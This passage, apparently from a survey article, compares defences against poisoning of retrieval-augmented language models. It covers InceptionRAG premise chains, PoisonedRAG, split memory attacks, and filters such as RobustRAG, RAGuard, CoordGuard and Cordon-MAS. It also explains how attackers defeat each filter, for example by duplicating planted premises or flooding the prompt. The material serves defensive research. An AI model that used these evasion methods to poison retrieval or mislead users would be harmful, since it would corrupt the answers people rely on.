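The proof also assumes that the attacker can write to a source that the register accepts. The register can be very effective against attackers without that access. In a small test with ten sets of PoisonedRAG passages, the attack succeeded seven times without the checks and never with them, because the passages had no entry in the register. This check doesn't depend on a document's content, so it should block a planted chain from an unregistered source just as well. It doesn't stop an attacker who edits a company wiki or public website that the system already trusts.

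Checks that read the content can also struggle with split attacks. Giovanny and colleagues cite an attack on AI agents' stored memory that spread its goal over several harmless-looking records. Defences that reviewed each record separately reduced the attack's success by only 3.7% to 14.9%, whereas they reduced the success of attacks that didn't rely on combining records by 75% to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tested InceptionRAG, the attack with the World Cup pair, against five published filters, some of which also compare documents with each other. The table compares its success rate with that of two PoisonedRAG passages, in per cent, averaged over the three question sets.

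| Filter | What it looks for | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3 | 87.2 |
| AVFilter | Documents that attract unusual attention inside the model | 34.1 | 69.2 |
| FilterRAG | Unusually dense keywords | 17.3 | 37.6 |
| MIS | Contradictions between documents | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| RAGForensics | Texts responsible for a wrong answer | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| RAGDefender | Similarities between documents | 7.0 | 31.9 |

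All five filters weakened both attacks, but four of them weakened InceptionRAG proportionally less than PoisonedRAG. The difference was greatest with RAGForensics, which left InceptionRAG with 58% of its original success and PoisonedRAG with 19%.

These results are for the full attack, so a filter may have reacted to the text added to the premises, or to the user's question copied into the documents. Plain premises might pass the filter more often, but they mislead the model less often.

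### A separate answer from each document

A model can't connect two premises if it never reads them together. HODOR, a defence that Zhang and colleagues built against their own attack, has the model answer the question from each retrieved document separately, then takes a majority vote. In the World Cup example, the model reads only the claim about the Olympics in one run and only the link in another. Neither is enough on its own to conclude that Argentina won the World Cup.

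HODOR reduced InceptionRAG's success on all the question sets and models tested. It also markedly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two articles, and no single run has both. The defence can't stop the model from combining false premises without also stopping it from combining true ones.

An earlier defence, RobustRAG, also isolates documents before combining the answers, and it comes with a guarantee. A simple vote illustrates how such a guarantee works. Suppose each retrieved document gives one vote and at most m are planted. Replacing a genuine document with a planted one can remove a vote from the correct answer and add one to the target answer, which reduces the correct answer's lead by at most two votes. If that lead is more than 2m votes without an attack, the planted documents cannot overturn it.

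For example, if seven of ten documents support the correct answer and one supports the target answer, the lead is six votes. Two planted documents can cut the lead to two votes, and three can produce a tie. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the planted documents contain, so it covers chains as well as direct false claims. But it requires enough genuine documents that each lead the model to the correct answer.

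In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) tested cases where that condition often fails. They gave a model five texts per Natural Questions item, including up to three planted texts that all supported the same wrong answer. With RobustRAG, the model gave that answer on 22.8% of questions when one planted text reached the prompt, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. The questions differed between these groups, so the number of planted texts may not explain the whole increase. RobustRAG also reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack.

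Two planted texts out of five can win the vote despite being a minority, because the three genuine texts may each give a different answer or none at all.

Dahal and Xiong found a similar problem with an adapted version of RobustRAG and just one planted passage per question. On HotpotQA, the defence removed the target answer from 15 responses but introduced it into 15 others, so the total did not change. On Natural Questions, where a single text often contains the full answer, the number of responses with the target answer fell from 64 to 42. These counts use text matching, so some of the responses where the defence introduced the target may mention it without giving it as the answer.

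A compromise is to divide the documents into groups and have the model answer from each group separately. If a system randomly divides ten documents into two groups of five, a planted pair has a 44% chance of landing in the same group. With five groups of two, the chance is 11%. Two genuine documents that need to be read together are separated just as often, so smaller groups make the system safer only by reducing its ability to combine facts.

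### Blocking attention between documents

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes a milder form of isolation. A language model's attention mechanism lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so a planted document can normally affect how the model represents the genuine documents that follow it. The proposed defence blocks attention between retrieved documents but still lets the question and the answer draw on all of them. The operator needs control over the model's attention, which usually requires an open model.

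The table shows attack success rates in per cent for Llama 8B with ten retrieved documents, first with normal attention and then with the defence. Dekel and colleagues put the planted documents in the prompt themselves and used 1,000 questions from each set.

| Planted documents | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 → 28 | 41 → 11 | 36 → 10 |
| 2 | 77 → 50 | 55 → 27 | 47 → 24 |
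| 3 | 82 → 67 | 66 → 49 | 55 → 43 |

Blocking attention between documents helps most when only one document is planted. When there are several, they all support the same false answer and the model still reads all of them when it answers, so the defence doesn't remove the effect of repetition. With three planted documents, adding RAGDefender reduced the attack success rates to 26%, 18% and 14%.

Dekel and colleagues didn't test chained sets in these experiments. Blocking attention probably wouldn't stop one, because the model could still connect the premises while answering. They conclude from the HotpotQA results that the defence doesn't prevent the model from combining facts across documents. If they are right, the model should still be able to combine planted premises. The defence reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but brief extra training restored it.

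### Removing one document at a time

An operator can also use the leave-one-out test as a filter. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all the retrieved documents and once more without each document in turn. For a document d, the score is

A(d) = 1 − s(d) + 0.5 × max(0, H(all) − H(without d)).

Here s(d) is the similarity between the two answers, and H measures the model's uncertainty. A document scores high if removing it changes the answer, and higher still if removing it also makes the model more certain. The system discards the document with the highest score before giving its final answer. With five documents, this takes six runs instead of one.

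Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, with at most one planted document among the five retrieved texts. No attack succeeded in any completed test. However, the attacks were weak even without a defence, succeeding on at most 10.1% of questions against the same kind of retriever. Each test included only 33 to 190 questions that the attack could affect.

The method is well suited to a subset-minimal set. In the World Cup example, removing either planted document changes the answer from "Argentina" to "France", if the genuine documents support France. Both planted documents therefore score high, and discarding either one stops the attack.

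Removing an honest document can also change the model's answer. Suppose one company document says the Leeds office handles refunds, and another says Priya manages that office. If an employee asks who is in charge of refunds, removing either document changes the answer. A filter that acted on this change alone would discard a document the model needed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their signals weaken for questions that require several facts.

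The uncertainty term might help distinguish the two cases. Without the false premise, the genuine documents all support France, so the model should become more certain. But removing one of the documents about Leeds leaves the model without an answer, so it should become less certain, which adds nothing to the score. This difference may disappear if no genuine document answers the question. Kumar and colleagues don't report how well each term works alone. Until someone measures that, a high score is a reason to check a document but doesn't prove that it is false.

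Redundant documents cause the opposite problem. Removing one of the three news reports about Tim Cook, for example, doesn't change the answer. Kumar and colleagues call such coordinated attacks the main known weakness of their method. They propose running the method again after each removal, but haven't reported results for this version. Repeating it won't help much if no planted document stands out in the first round.

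A redundant set survives the removal of any single document only if every necessary document has a substitute. If the attacker plants two versions of a premise but only one link, removing the link still breaks the attack. Planting two versions of each prevents this, so doubling a planted pair to four documents can be enough to defeat the method. The operator could respond by removing two documents at a time, but for ten documents this takes another 45 runs, and the attacker could add a third version of each.

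### Groups of similar documents

Extra copies are easier to detect by comparing the documents with each other. Li and colleagues developed CoordGuard, which looks for retrieved texts that resemble both the question and one another. For texts i and j, it calculates

W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(q(i), q(j)),

where S(i, j) is the similarity between the texts and q is each text's similarity to the question. CoordGuard links the pairs with unusually high values for that prompt, and the linked texts form groups. It then scores each group by its internal similarity, relevance to the question and size, and removes the group with the highest score.

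Li and colleagues kept the questions and genuine evidence the same and varied the number of planted passages from zero to three. With no planted passages, the undefended model gave the target answer on 6.4% of questions. The table shows the percentages with planted passages.

| Planted passages | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.4 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| CoordGuard | 21.3 | 6.7 | 8.1 |

With CoordGuard, one planted passage was more dangerous than two or three. A single planted passage has no other to resemble, so CoordGuard removes it only if it happens to resemble a genuine text. The drop from 48.4% to 21.3% is also unimpressive, because CoordGuard removed about half of the five texts on average, and removing half at random would have a similar effect.

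The main drawback is that CoordGuard also removes genuine evidence. When there was no attack, it still removed texts on about 90% of questions, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. This is partly because it compares each pair of texts with the other pairs in the same prompt, so some pairs stand out even when all the texts are genuine. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

A more cautious version removes a group only if its score is unusually high compared with scores from clean questions. One such version kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack succeeded on 33.1% of questions, up from 16.7% with the version that always removes a group.

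Preventing the target answer also doesn't ensure a correct one. The version that always removes a group restored the correct answer on only 21% of the questions where the attack had misled the undefended model. On 61%, the model gave some other answer. Replacing the removed texts with genuine ones from further down the search results raised the share of correct answers to 40%.

*GuardRAG* describes a similar defence that retrieves ten texts instead of five, drops near-identical copies and groups the rest by similarity. It then removes the most suspicious group, but only if it contains at least three texts. With five PoisonedRAG passages and Llama 2 13B, the defence reduced the attack's success from 77–87% to 2–8%, depending on the question set.

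The defence works less well when planted texts differ from each other or honest texts resemble each other. Attackers who knew how it worked chose planted passages that resembled each other less, and succeeded on 23% of questions. In a test without an attack, the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages. The paraphrases formed tight groups, so the defence removed many of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

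Neither study tested a chain of premises. Li and colleagues ran a "premise-splitting" test, but every planted passage in it still supported the target answer. A planted pair is smaller than GuardRAG's minimum group size, so GuardRAG would normally leave it in place unless the pair formed a group with a genuine text.

CoordGuard can remove pairs of documents, and the documents it groups don't have to support the same answer. When each planted passage supported a different wrong answer, CoordGuard still found a group in 94% of cases, because the passages were about the same subject. It might therefore detect the World Cup pair, especially if both documents contain a copy of the question. RAGDefender also compares documents and was, on average, the most effective of the five filters against InceptionRAG. An attacker could make the premises less alike, but the retriever might then fail to return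 one of them.

### When planted documents fill the prompt

Comparing documents becomes harder when there are no genuine ones left to compare them with. Dahal and Xiong's retrieval-score detectors had this problem, catching 59 of 60 successful HotpotQA attacks with one planted passage but none of 96 with five. The result was almost the same when Mistral 7B answered the questions, with a detector based on gaps between scores catching 78 of 80 attacks with one planted passage and none of 100 with five.

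The researchers considered whether the detectors failed because the system processed planted and genuine texts differently. They applied the same length limit to both and tried another similarity measure. The detectors still failed with five planted passages, so the planted texts' similar scores remain the more likely explanation.

CoordGuard may have the same weakness, because it also looks for pairs that stand out within a prompt. If all five texts were planted, it would probably remove some and leave others that were sufficient on their own. Li and colleagues planted at most three. Retrieving ten texts, as GuardRAG does, brings in more genuine texts for comparison, but an attacker who can plant ten documents might fill all ten places.

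### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Some defences instead treat agreement between documents as a reason to trust them. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several model-based agents. One agent extracts short factual claims from the documents, a second checks those claims against each other, and a third decides whether the remaining claims can answer the question. The last agent writes the answer without seeing the original documents.

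The second agent calculates a risk score for each claim:

R = I × (1 − S).

The agent scores each claim's risk as I × (1 − S), where I is the claim's influence on the answer, measured by removing it, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The agent rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. A false claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the agent rejects it. If other planted documents raise its support to 0.8, the score falls to 0.18 and the agent doesn't reject it. Those documents may also reduce the claim's influence, because removing it no longer changes the answer.

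Cordon-MAS reduced the share of responses endorsing the false answer from 27.5% to 2.1% against standard attacks with a single planted document, averaged over five question sets. When the attacker planted documents that supported each other, 70.3% got past the check for agreement and 63.3% got through the whole system. Yu and colleagues call this the main limit of their defence. If the attacker controls all the documents the agent compares, their agreement provides no independent evidence.

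Yu and colleagues also tested an extra check that uses the model's knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. On scientific claims, with five planted documents presented as corrections of earlier research, the attack still succeeded on 26% of questions, compared with 62% without a defence. They recommend adding information from outside the retrieved documents, such as a trusted database or records of where each document came from.

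It is less clear how Cordon-MAS would handle a planted chain. A premise that appears in only one document has little support and may strongly affect the answer, so its risk score could be high. But Yu and colleagues warn that the later agents can't detect chains of inference that span several documents, because the first agent processes each document separately. They don't report a test on planted chains. Without an attack, the system answered 60% of questions on average but only 40% on HotpotQA, so it probably also has trouble with legitimate chains.

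### Matching defences to attacks

No study of these defences tested them on true statements arranged to mislead, such as the posts that led models to accept rumours about the Charlie Hebdo attack. Answering from each post separately might help, because few of the posts establish the rumour on their own, but it would also stop the model from drawing sound conclusions from several posts. The deletion experiment by Hu and colleagues showed that removing one post would often have no effect.

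The table summarises how each type of defence is likely to perform. Entries marked "measured" come from tests of that type of defence, or of the removal it relies on, against that type of set. Entries marked "inferred" follow from how the defence works. The measured results for minimal chains come from InceptionRAG, whose pairs may not all be subset-minimal.

| Defence | Minimal chain | Redundant support | Arranged true statements |
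|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents by their content | Reduces success, but many attacks get through (measured) | Usually works better than against chains (measured) | Finds no false statement (inferred) |
| Checking for registered sources | Works if the source is unregistered (inferred) | Works if the source is unregistered (measured in ten cases) | Works if the source is unregistered (inferred) |
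| Answering from each document separately | Reduces success, but also breaks honest chains (measured) | Fails when planted answers outvote correct ones (measured) | May help, but also blocks sound conclusions (inferred) |
| Blocking attention between documents | Probably has little effect (inferred) | Helps less as copies are added (measured) | Probably has little effect (inferred) |
| Removing one document at a time | Exposes the set, but also flags honest chains (inferred) | Misses it if no document is essential (inferred) | Misses most cases (measured by deleting posts) |
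| Looking for groups of similar documents | Reduces success (measured for RAGDefender); may miss small or dissimilar sets (inferred) | Works well if enough genuine texts remain (measured) | May confuse it with honest reports on the same event (inferred) |
| Looking for unusual retrieval scores | May work if the documents closely copy the question (inferred) | Fails when copies fill the prompt (measured) | Probably fails (inferred) |
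| Trusting claims that other documents support | May reject the premises, along with honest ones (inferred) | Often fails (measured) | Probably fails, because the false step is in no document (inferred) |
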